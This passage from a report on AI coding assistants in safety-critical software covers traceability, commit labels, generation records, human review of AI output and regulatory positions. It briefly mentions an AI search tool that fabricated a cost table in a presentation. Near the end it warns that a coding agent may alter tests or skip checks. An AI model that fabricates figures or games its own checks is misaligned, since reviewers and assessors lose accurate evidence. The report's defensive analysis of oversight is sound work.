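Other studies report higher figures for easier tasks. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found uniformly high precision but recall of only 47 to 75 per cent when models linked documentation to code. *TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) checked existing links between two levels of car requirements and judged 98.87 per cent of 2,132 pairs correctly. When the tool looked for missing links, 85.5 per cent of its results were correct.

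Niu and colleagues' figures do not apply to source code. All their requirements concern fault codes in one automotive system, such as the code a control unit sets when an expected message fails to arrive. The higher-level requirements follow only four patterns, and the model was given similar pairs that people had labelled. A link from "feedback for a visited site" to a Java file called `ControlData` is much harder to recognise.

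*TraceLLM* (2026) concludes that fully automatic link recovery remains an open problem and presents its tool as a way to narrow an analyst's search. The measured accuracy is adequate for that role. If a team records links as it writes the code, a model can look for any the team missed, and a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that all recovery methods work retrospectively, and proposes building the links into the codebase. This takes little effort with a coding assistant, because the engineer usually knows which requirement prompted the request.

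### Labels on commits

The simplest way to record a model's involvement is to label the commit, the unit in which developers submit changes to version control. The Linux kernel adopted guidance on AI assistants in February 2026 (Linux kernel, *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, 2026). Under this guidance, commits made with an AI assistant should include an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the tool and the model version. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code.

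By July, some developers wanted to drop the model's name. The name was free advertising that added "little or no useful information", according to a patch by Christian Brauner that Jonathan Corbet posted for discussion in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (Corbet, 2026). Theodore Tso, whom Chehab (2026) quotes in a related thread, noted that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. The wording in the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* has since changed to "Assisted-by: LLM", with optional names of specialised analysis tools. Konstantin Ryabitsev had suggested adding what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests.

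For a safety team, a record of what the model was used for would be a valuable addition, since it could show that a model wrote both a function and its tests. The model version is also valuable because a company that finds a fault in one generated function will want to find the others that the same model wrote, whereas kernel reviewers mainly need to judge the patch in front of them.

Projects closer to embedded products still ask contributors to record the model version. Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices whose developers are aiming for SIL 3 certification, asks for both the tool and the model version in its *Contribution Guidelines*. PX4, an autopilot for drones and other vehicles, goes further. Its *AI Coding Assistants* requires a label with the model's name on every commit that contains AI-assisted code, documentation or commit text, and makes undisclosed use grounds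 for removing the contribution.

No project can fully enforce such a rule. PX4's maintainers acknowledge that reviewers cannot reliably detect AI use. Corbet reported that at least one kernel maintainer was removing the labels before applying patches. In a company, engineers who use a banned assistant are unlikely to label their commits. A label is therefore fairly good evidence that a model helped write the code, but its absence is only weak evidence that none did.

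A label also covers a whole commit, so it does not separate 40 generated lines from 200 handwritten ones in the same commit. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* ask contributors to explain which parts a tool affected and to include the prompts, or a summary of them if the session was long. The guidelines apply to a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up, but not to spelling corrections or renamed variables. A safety team could use the same boundary to avoid arguing about every automatic completion.

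### Records that outlast the tools

Safety evidence typically sits in several systems. *Bringing Functional Safety to the SBOM* (Pappler, 2025) describes plans in PDF files, requirements in various management systems, test results in spreadsheets and code in Git. Links between these records break where they cross from one system to another. Pappler, a safety consultant, suggests that the industry often exchanges safety information in spreadsheets.

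Pappler is helping to extend SPDX, an open format for software bills of materials, which list the components of a product. The first release candidate of version 3.1 appeared in January 2026, and SPDX (2026) warned that features might still change. The new version's safety profile adds standard entries for requirements, verification and evidence. A supplier could use them to link a source file to its requirement, the requirement to its test, and the test result to a report that is evidence of it, all in machine-readable form. The customer's tools could then find gaps without anyone retyping the data.

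SPDX can already record a person, an organisation or a piece of software as an "agent". A fuller description of agents, including their roles and qualifications, has moved to version 3.2, along with an entry for tasks. A task entry would list the task's inputs, the agent that performed it, the conditions for completion and, optionally, the configuration of the environment. A generation record would fit this structure well, with the prompt as an input and the model as an agent. Until version 3.2 is released, companies will need their own format for part of the record.

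Tools also have to be updated for version 3.1. *BASIL* (Pellecchia, 2026) lists the gaps in a traceability tool that Red Hat developed for ISO 26262 work. In June 2026, the tool still exported its raw database contents as annotations and did not use the new verification entries. The presentation also covers an MCP server through which an AI model could query, create and update traceability data. A link that a model creates this way needs a record of its origin and a reviewer, just as code does.

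A record is of little use if the code it describes has disappeared. Participants at the June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems, heard examples of repositories that had vanished, including those on Google Code in 2015, leaving companies unable to check what had gone into a safety-qualified program. *From Best Practices to Evidence* (Urribarri, 2026) reports that Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, addresses this with an identifier called a SWHID, which became an international standard in April 2025.

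A SWHID is calculated from the content, so anyone with the file can recalculate it, and changing a single character changes the identifier. A version label such as "release 2.1" lacks this protection because someone can attach it to different code. Extra fields can add the file's path, its original location or a range of lines (toscalix, 2026, slide deck). The line range is useful for generated code because it can identify five generated lines inside a long handwritten file.

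A brake supplier can calculate SWHIDs for its private code, but the identifiers don't preserve the files. The supplier has to keep its own archive because Software Heritage collects only public code. Pappler and Urribarri agreed at the workshop to work on connecting SPDX's safety profile with SWHIDs, which would let people identify a component in a safety case and help them retrieve it years later.

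### One function with a complete record

In the valve example, an engineer notices the unrequested line and deletes it. A colleague writes the test from REQ-012 without looking at the function.

```c
/* REQ-012, version 3 */
bool valve_must_close(uint16_t pressure_mbar)
{
    return (pressure_mbar >= 8000U);
}

/* ATP-012-A: expected results taken from REQ-012 */
assert(valve_must_close(7999U)  == false);
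assert(valve_must_close(8000U)  == true);
assert(valve_must_close(65535U) == true);
```

The assistant's original version would have failed the last test, which uses the largest possible input. The question about broken sensors that came up in that version is fair, but the answer belongs in a requirement that safety engineers have approved.

A complete generation record for the function could contain the following fields.

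| Field | Entry for this function | What a hosted model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | REQ-012, version 3 | Everything; the company holds the data |
| Prompt and context | Full text, instruction file and supplied code, with a SWHID for each file | Everything except instructions that the vendor adds |
| Model | Assistant's version and the model's dated name, such as GPT-5-2025-08-07 | The name, but no copy or checksum of the model |
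| Settings | Temperature, seed and output limit | Only the settings that the vendor exposes |
| Server | Date, time and configuration fingerprint | A fingerprint from some vendors, but not the hardware or load |
| Original output | Function with the line for 65,535 | Everything the vendor returns |
| Human changes | Line for 65,535 deleted, with the engineer's name and reason | Everything; the company holds the data |
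| Committed code | SWHID of the file, lines 1 to 5 | Everything; the company holds the data |
| Tests | ATP-012-A, its author, source and result | Everything; the company holds the data |
| Review | Reviewer, date, checks performed and decision | Everything; the company holds the data |

The most useful entries for an auditor are ones the company can produce itself. The requirement's version shows whether the code is out of date. If version 4 lowers the limit to 7,500 millibars, a script can list every function that still refers to version 3. The original output and the changes people made to it show that somebody read the code closely enough to delete a line. The test's author and source show whether the test is independent of the code.

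The prompt helps to explain a fault. If the engineer typed "close the valve above 8 bar" when REQ-012 includes 8 bar itself, the mistake came from the prompt, and other functions by the same engineer may need checking. If the prompt quoted REQ-012 correctly and the code still used `>` instead of `>=`, other functions from the same model should be checked. For an agent, the context must include the files it opened and the messages it received from the compiler and tests. The kernel project accepts a summary for long sessions, which would be easier to read but might leave out the file that led to the agent's mistake.

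Temperature and seed help least, since a hosted model may not return the same code even with identical settings. A logged setting may also differ from the one the server applied. Banerjee and colleagues report setting GPT-5's temperature to zero, although GPT-5 does not let users set it. An assistant should therefore log both the settings the company requested and any that the vendor's server confirms.

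A company that runs an open-weight model itself can fill the gaps in the last column with a checksum of the parameters, the full instructions and the state of the server. But it often cannot find out what data the model was trained on, so it cannot tell from the record whether a generated function reproduces someone else's licensed code.

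## Human review as the safeguard: the safety-critical Linux community

The generation record for the valve function ends with a reviewer's name. A company can leave its coding assistant unqualified largely because it expects that reviewer and the tests to catch the assistant's mistakes. In June 2026, engineers at ELISA's three-day workshop in London discussed how much they can rely on human review. Their situation is unusual because they want to use Linux, a very large program that people wrote without following a safety standard, in safety-critical products. They are at least as interested in using AI to check old code as in using it to write new code.

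### No certification credit for AI output

Olivier Charrier, of the embedded software company Wind River, opened the discussion of AI tools. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) says these tools can do useful work, such as writing requirements for existing code and generating tests from descriptions in ordinary language. He doubts that an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement, because its results are probabilistic. He also asks what training the model has had and whether anyone can estimate how many faults it will miss or explain its decisions.

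ELISA's working assumption is therefore that teams should use AI, keep a human in the loop, and claim no credit for AI output until the qualification standards cover it. For example, an assistant could draft 40 tests for a brake function. An engineer would compare each test with the requirement, and the team could then use the tests as evidence, as if a colleague had drafted them. But the team could not skip that comparison, or any other required check, on the grounds that the assistant is usually right.

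The assumption is sound, but variable output is not the main reason. Even if the output were repeatable, Charrier's question about missed faults would remain unanswered. The participants also discussed the draft rules for AI tools listed in ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

### NVIDIA's 2.6 million MISRA findings

Human review is easy to arrange for 40 tests, but engineers at NVIDIA had far more to examine. In *Taming the Violation Tsunami*, Gurvitz, Singha and colleagues (2026) ran the static analyser Coverity on version 6.17 of the Linux kernel. Coverity reported 2,648,405 MISRA violations in 2.35 million lines of code, an average of more than one per line.

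Other teams had checked only the safety-critical parts, skipped rules with many violations, or treated the areas with the most violations as the riskiest. Gurvitz and colleagues consider raw counts meaningless because most violations pose no risk. They instead have a language model examine each finding together with the surrounding code and put it into one of three classes:

- "Deviated" means that the code contains proof that the violation cannot cause a failure.
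- "Potential issue" means that the violation might cause a failure, or that nothing proves it cannot.
- "Unknown" means that the model could not reach a conclusion, usually because it lacked context.

In a later stage, the model tries to write a test that makes a violation cause a failure. If it succeeds, the engineers treat the violation as a bug.

Rule 17.7, which requires a program to use the values that its functions return, shows why sorting is worthwhile. The kernel breaks this rule 7,917 times by ignoring the result of `_printk`, which writes log messages. This is harmless unless a safety function depends on a log message. The engineers therefore write a single "permit" that justifies all of these violations, which an ordinary text search finds without AI.

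Rule 17.7 also led the engineers to a previously unknown security flaw. A function that copies data ignores the error from another function it calls, which can fail, for instance, when memory runs out. When that call fails, the copy never happens, and the kernel can pass the old contents of the destination memory to an ordinary program. A team that had dropped the rule because of its thousands of harmless violations would have missed this flaw.

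The computing time is manageable. For 584 violations of a rule about uninitialised variables, the model needed 1,749 queries and 31 minutes. At that rate, one virtual machine would process all 2.6 million findings in about 98 days. Human review is the bottleneck because NVIDIA's procedure requires a reviewed record for each accepted deviation. If an engineer spent five minutes on every finding, reviewing the kernel would take about 138 working years. In a faster run, the tool handled 12,010 violations of another rule in 35 seconds, but the engineers had postponed the deviation records.

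People can therefore review the permits but not every finding, and one mistaken permit can hide thousands of violations. Gurvitz and colleagues give no rate for the most dangerous error, in which the model marks a real fault as "deviated". The security flaw shows that the method can find faults, but not how many it wrongly dismisses. Engineers could estimate that rate by re-examining a random sample of dismissed findings. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. Among a million dismissed findings, that would still allow for almost 10,000 mistakes.

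The workshop's participants agreed to revive ELISA's Tools Working Group and make sorting such findings its first task. Companies that scan the same public kernel get many of the same findings, so they could share the review. Each company would still have to check whether a generally harmless violation is also harmless in its own product.

### A fabricated figure and hollow manuals

NVIDIA's presentation also contained an AI error. The slides include a cost table from Perplexity, an AI search tool, with a note that the data might be wrong or outdated. According to ELISA, the presenter told the audience to disregard a cost comparison from an AI search tool because it had turned out to be fabricated.

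The mistake did no harm, and the presenter corrected it openly. But people who check software for a living missed it in a talk about checking software, even though they had labelled the table as AI-generated. Readers who see such a label know to be careful, but they still have nothing to check the number against.

Nicole Pappler, the consultant who works on SPDX's safety profile, raised a similar concern about safety manuals. A safety manual tells companies what they must do to use a component safely in their products. AI can now quickly produce a plausible manual of 20 to 30 pages, but the manual may not cover the right assumptions. These include the supplier's assumptions about the product and the product maker's assumptions about the component.

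One of NVIDIA's "potential issues" is that the kernel stops detecting timed-out disk requests if it cancels a particular work item at the wrong moment. NVIDIA's engineers suggest that the product's maker either guard all disk access with a watchdog timer or use the disk only during startup. A generated manual could give sensible general advice about watchdogs but leave out this condition, and a reviewer who read only the manual would not notice.

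The University of York likewise warns that nobody can judge work from the result alone when its quality depends more on the process. The workshop's participants proposed treating the safety manual as an integration guide, an index to the information that a product's maker needs. A reviewer can at least follow each entry in an index to its source.

### Tuning AI reviewers against missed defects

Other NVIDIA engineers want to use AI to review documents before using it to write them. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool that comments on the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, but cannot edit them. A wrong comment may waste an engineer's time or create false confidence, but it does not put an error directly into the requirements.

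Di Miscio and Saracino expect the tool to need no qualification under ISO 26262. They rate its impact as TI2, because it could mask an error, and their confidence in detecting its mistakes as TD1, which together give TCL1. The TD1 rating depends partly on human review and later checks, so they do not allow the tool to be the only evidence that a requirement is adequate.

They also propose tuning such tools to miss as few defects as possible, even if that means more false alarms: "Better an annoying alert than an invisible defect." This makes sense as long as engineers keep reading the alerts. For example, a project might have 1,000 requirements, 20 of them faulty. A cautious setting might flag 14 faulty requirements and 20 sound ones, while a sensitive setting might flag 19 faulty ones and 200 sound ones. The sensitive setting finds five more faults, but 91 per cent of its alerts are false.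 If engineers grow impatient and wrongly dismiss six of the 19 real faults, they are left with 13, fewer than the cautious setting found.

AI reviewers also affect where people look. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found a greater number of minor issues, but not of serious ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes that they did not save time either. The models used in the experiment are old, but a better model could make people even less likely to look elsewhere.

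Reviewers cannot find some faults unless they know the requirement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with planted bugs, in which AI detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One bug made aircraft maintenance due only when both the flight hours and the number of flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. The code looks reasonable to anyone who does not know the maintenance rule, and tuning cannot supply that knowledge.

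### Autonomy, impact and observability

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the SAE engineering congress in Detroit in April, classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output, and the observability of the resulting artefact. Observability can be read as how easily people can see whether the artefact is right. The table applies these three criteria to uses from the workshop and to ordinary code generation. Its gradings are illustrative and do not come from Thomas and Wagner.

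| Use | Autonomy | Impact of an error | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a C function | Low if an engineer merges it | High in a safety function | High: engineers can compile, analyse and test it |
| Reviewing requirements | Low: the tool cannot edit | A defect stays in the requirements | Mixed: engineers see the alerts but not the omissions |
| Sorting MISRA findings | High for findings that nobody rechecks | A real fault looks harmless | Low for dismissed findings |
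| Drafting a safety manual | Low if an engineer approves it | Customers use the component wrongly | Low: a missing assumption leaves no trace |

Code is more observable than the other artefacts, so a company that forbids generated code but lets a model draft its safety manual may have banned the use that is easier to check.

Thomas and Wagner also examine how culture and psychology affect trust in these tools, and warn against both relying on them too much and rejecting them without good reason. They conclude that language models offer substantial benefits but pose significant risks without safeguards.

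*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) includes an example of over-reliance. One participant was "not entirely sure" about a change but trusted the AI on "a gut feeling". Such reasons were rare, as only 3.42 per cent of participants' explanations referred to the AI at all, but people may rely on a tool without mentioning it.

Unwarranted rejection is harder to notice than unwarranted acceptance because it produces no faulty code. A team that refused on principle to let a model examine MISRA findings would still have the kernel flaw without knowing it. Both mistakes come from judging the tool instead of each result, which is easiest to do when results are hard to check.

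### NASA's analysis of assurance arguments

The assurance arguments in a safety case are especially hard to check. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that language models can help with these arguments. They found 14 works on the subject, most of which proposed using models to write parts of arguments or to find "defeaters", reasons to doubt an argument.

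Only eight of the works described a study of effectiveness, and Graydon and Lehman found none of these convincing. Some researchers quizzed models about the notation for safety arguments, but the answers are in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one test, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully identified more than half of the known defeaters, but it might have seen the published example during training. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what a real certification requires.

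Models have improved greatly since May 2025, but higher scores on the same tests would not resolve these objections. A better test would use an unpublished argument from a real project, with gaps that the project's engineers had planted.

Graydon and Lehman also object that engineers would be supervising a model's argument instead of writing their own. Writing an argument forces engineers to think about how the system could fail. Supervising one is a different task, and they say "we don't know how well humans do it". They also doubt the savings, because thinking takes most of the effort and a model mostly saves typing. They suggest comparing models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

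### How many defects reviewers find

Experiments with code have begun to measure how well people supervise AI. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

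Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners caught 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

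Safety engineers would probably do better than these participants, because only seven were advanced programmers, none had a second reviewer, and all were judging work they had requested themselves. The finding about confidence is more worrying for safety work, because a signature on a review form mostly records that the reviewer was confident.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the code labelled as AI-generated for up to 60 per cent longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The researchers did not measure whether the practitioners found more faults. Fourteen participants used the prompt shown in the label, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Checking code against the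 prompt is risky because the prompt can misstate the requirement, as in the valve example.

### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers also have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The table compares early 2025 with 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review.

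| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. But reversals reflect only faults that somebody has noticed, and a fault in a brake controller may appear only under a rare combination of inputs.

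A safety team that let a third of its changes through without human review could not claim high confidence in catching the assistant's errors. Reviewing every change would mean longer queues or faster reviews. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the size and number of AI-written changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. One said review work is "not factored into anything".

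In an example with invented numbers, a team writes code containing 100 defects and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 escape. The team then adopts an assistant and produces three times as much code with the same density of defects.

| Situation | Defects written | Share caught | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Output triples | 300 | 80% | 60 |
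| Output triples and reviewers tire | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| The same, with automatic checks that first remove half the defects | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| The same, with those checks and a second, independent reviewer | 300 | 92% | 24 |

If the detection rate stays the same, tripling the code triples the number of escaped defects. If tired reviewers catch 60 per cent of defects instead of 80, the share they miss doubles, so six times as many defects escape as before. Even for very good reviewers, a fall from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the share they miss. To keep the number of escaped defects at 20, reviewers would have to catch 93 per cent of all defects while reading three times as much code, or the assistant would have to write code with a third of the previous defect density.

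### The case for review

The defense of human review rests on the last two rows of the illustration. Safety standards already require teams to review and test code that people write, because people make mistakes too. A company that adopts an assistant can build on its existing reviewers, checklists and records. The business software company in He and colleagues' study could let changes bypass its human reviewers, but if a brake supplier did the same, an assessor would ask for the missing reviews.

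Review can also be independent, as in the brake example, where the second engineer did not write the prompt and works from the requirement. Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of defects catch 84 per cent between them if their mistakes are unrelated. They lose much of this benefit if both start from the same AI review, since each will tend to focus on what it flags.

Automatic checks do not tire, and they make silent defects visible. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed faulty code when a check failed but missed most of the silent defects. When a compiler, static analyser or requirement-based test can expose a fault, reviewers do not have to find it by reading and can concentrate on what tools cannot judge, such as whether a valve should stay open when its sensor breaks.

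This defence holds only while the team has enough reviewers, so a safety team should generate no more code than it can review. It also needs to know what share of defects its reviewers catch, which it can estimate by planting known defects in code before review and removing them afterwards. Planted defects may also keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

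## What regulators and standards bodies say about AI tools in development

Regulators and assessors decide whether a company may rely on its own reviewers and tests instead of qualifying its coding assistant. In September 2026, the European aviation regulator, EASA, said that an AI tool may go unqualified as long as somebody else checks its output, a position close to the ELISA workshop's "no credit" rule. Most of the new standards for AI and safety cover AI inside the product rather than AI tools used to develop it.

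### EASA's filter for AI tools

In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) proposes a "domain-specific, risk-based filter" for deciding which AI-based tools need qualification. Tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on a tool's output without this verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

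The paper contributes to an international discussion, so aircraft suppliers still work to DO-178C and its companion DO-330. Its filter applies to tools used by "approved organisations" (companies with a regulator's approval for their aviation work). The paper never mentions coding assistants, and its examples are tools that find patterns in large data sets or help identify emerging risks. Applying the filter to generated code is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the filter depends on what happens to the output, whatever kind of output it is.

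DO-178C already exempts a tool from qualification if somebody verifies its output. EASA's paper adds the words "fully" and "independently" but defines neither. A workable reading of "fully" is that all of the output goes through every check that the software level requires, since testing every possible input is impractical for most functions. If a team reviews only one generated function in ten because the first hundred were fine, it is relying on the tool for the other nine.

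"Independently" is harder to define. At a minimum, someone other than the engineer who prompted the assistant should check the result. A stricter reading would also rule out checks that depend on the same model, such as tests written by the assistant that wrote the code.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic. The warning concerns AI systems in operation, but it applies just as well to a reviewer who has three times as much code to read as before. EASA also advises authorities to identify where companies already use AI in safety-related work, but a company could not report this accurately if its engineers used private chatbots against its policy.

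### What EASA is still drafting

EASA has divided its AI work for 2024 to 2027 into three strands, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. One strand explores new AI techniques, one makes rules, and one is called "trustworthy AI tools".

The exploratory strand has produced a series of concept papers that give guidance and prepare for later rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent during the operation. ELISA's slides on AI-based tooling list the paper among the documents that will matter for tools.

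The consultation closed on 12 August. On 5 December, EASA's consultation page still listed the paper as "Proposed Issue 3", with no outcome. The "comment-response document" on that page is the form for submitting comments, not EASA's replies to them.

Rulemaking is further along. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

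120magl's summary for drone pilots, *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, reports that NPA 2025-07 concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI, which includes coding assistants, for the future. It also lists "AI verification tools without independent human checks" among the exclusions, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If the summary is right, a company could not use these specifications to justify an AI reviewer whose work nobody checks. That would be consistent with the filter, which requires such a tool to be qualified.

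Ryan reports that Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification and compliance requirements, was one of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September. An engineer who checks only the requirements such a tool lists still relies on it for completeness. If the tool lists 60 of the 61 requirements that apply to a new sensor, the engineer can confirm that all 60 belong there without discovering the missing one.

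### Standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024, is the broadest published document on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not currently cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

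The report sorts uses of AI by "usage level". Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety-related system. At level C, AI can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D it is kept from affecting one. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI used "only during the development" of the system, for example as an offline support tool. B1 applies if the function developed with AI can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot. On this reading, an assistant that writes the code for closing a valve falls under B1, because the finished controller acts without human approval.

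A second scale grades the AI technology itself. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I and need to be supplemented with further methods for Class II, while no adequate methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. A large language model in Class III would have no recognised route to acceptance, even at level B1.

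That amounts to a ban on coding assistants only if the safety argument rests on the model. The C function that an assistant generates is ordinary software, and engineers can review and test it under IEC 61508 without knowing anything about the model's parameters. The report's classification does not spell out this distinction. The report is also informative only and contains no requirements, so a company cannot be assessed for compliance with it.

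ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469, is a technical specification whose three parts are meant to provide requirements, guidance and examples. The scope of Part 1 includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards institute DIN. That includes writing code and writing tests. Engineers are to use the specification together with the functional safety standard for their own industry.

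According to ELISA's slides, Appendix C of the draft covers classifying and qualifying AI tools. Of the documents in preparation, this appendix is the most directly relevant to coding assistants. To be useful to the brake supplier, it would have to specify at least whether a tool keeps its classification when the vendor changes the model, and whether one AI tool may count as the check on another.

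The specification is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. According to its introduction, it concerns AI elements "within on-board vehicle systems". It corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C, but not to B1 and B2, the levels for development tools.

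The ISO/PAS 8800 clause on confidence in tools covers tools for developing AI models, such as the frameworks that engineers use to train a neural network. It might cover an assistant that writes the training program for a pedestrian detector, since an error in that program could change what the detector learns. It does not cover an assistant that writes a brake function in C, so the supplier still has to classify that assistant under ISO 26262.

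EUROCAE and its American partner, SAE International, are writing ED-324, also called ARP6983, which covers aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. In August 2025, the group was aiming for June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from an earlier ballot, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE at a technical meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

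The first issue covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to Level C, so it could not support a machine-learning component in a Level A flight control computer. DO-178C sets no comparable limit on using an assistant to help write Level A code.

The presentation contains the reason for treating similar technology differently. A trained model's low-level design is "not directly traceable to functional needs", and people cannot directly understand it. Generated C code can be traced and read, so an aircraft that carries only the code, and not the model that wrote it, does not have this problem.

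| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover coding assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's filter | Position paper, September 2026 | By inference, as AI-based tools |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; responses to comments pending in September | Apparently not, since generative AI comes later |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Has usage levels for development tools, but no requirements |
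| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft | Yes, on the scope of Part 1 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | No, only tools for developing AI models |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | No, only machine learning in aeronautical systems |

There are therefore no rules yet written for coding assistants, but teams can follow the older rules on tools, which apply regardless of how a tool works internally. EASA's filter largely restates those rules for AI. Its main value is probably that it lets suppliers plan on the assumption that verified output will remain acceptable.

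### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to Chapter III, Section 2, of the Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight.

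For regulated products such as aircraft, cars and medical devices, the high-risk category covers AI that is the product itself or a safety component of it. A coding assistant that runs only on an engineer's computer is normally neither, so the high-risk requirements should not apply to it. The function it generates is not an AI system either, because a line of C that compares a pressure with a limit works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

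The EU AI Act considers whether a component's failure endangers health and safety, but a coding assistant used only in development is not a component of the product, even though its errors can also endanger people. If the assistant writes faulty code that leaves a valve open, the part that has failed is the function containing that code, which product law and the product's safety standard already cover. The same language model would be a component if the company built it into the product, for example to advise a pilot.

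The AI Act also puts duties on vendors of general-purpose AI models, but meeting those duties produces no evidence about a particular brake function. A vendor's statement of compliance with the Act is therefore unlikely to help a company much with an assessor. The Act's record-keeping requirement for high-risk systems does not oblige the company to store prompts for generated code, although it may have other good reasons to do so.

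### EASA's filter applied to three uses

An engineer at an avionics company asks an AI coding assistant for a pressure sensor driver. A colleague reviews the code against its requirements, and the project's static analyser checks it. The team then runs requirement-based tests on the real board, and a timing analysis covers the case where the sensor never replies. The assistant needs no qualification because the company has not dropped any checks because of it.

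This result may not hold in two cases. If the assistant is an agent, it may have compiled and tested the driver while writing it. The project should repeat the compilation and tests outside the agent's control, since an agent can alter a test or skip a check. The assistant may also have written the driver's design description. If nobody compares the description with the code, the next engineer to change the driver will rely on unverified output.

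**Generating the only tests for a function.** Suppose a requirement states that a warning shall sound whenever an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is not locked down. The gear has three possible states: up, moving and locked down. The function contains a mistake:

```c
return (height_ft < 500) && (gear == GEAR_UP);
```

An assistant generates three tests.

| Height | Landing gear | Expected result |
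|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | Up | Warning |
| 600 feet | Up | No warning |
| 400 feet | Locked down | No warning |

The crew gets no warning if the gear jams halfway, even though the function passes its tests and every expected result is correct. The tests also satisfy the strict coverage measure for Level A software, which requires them to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

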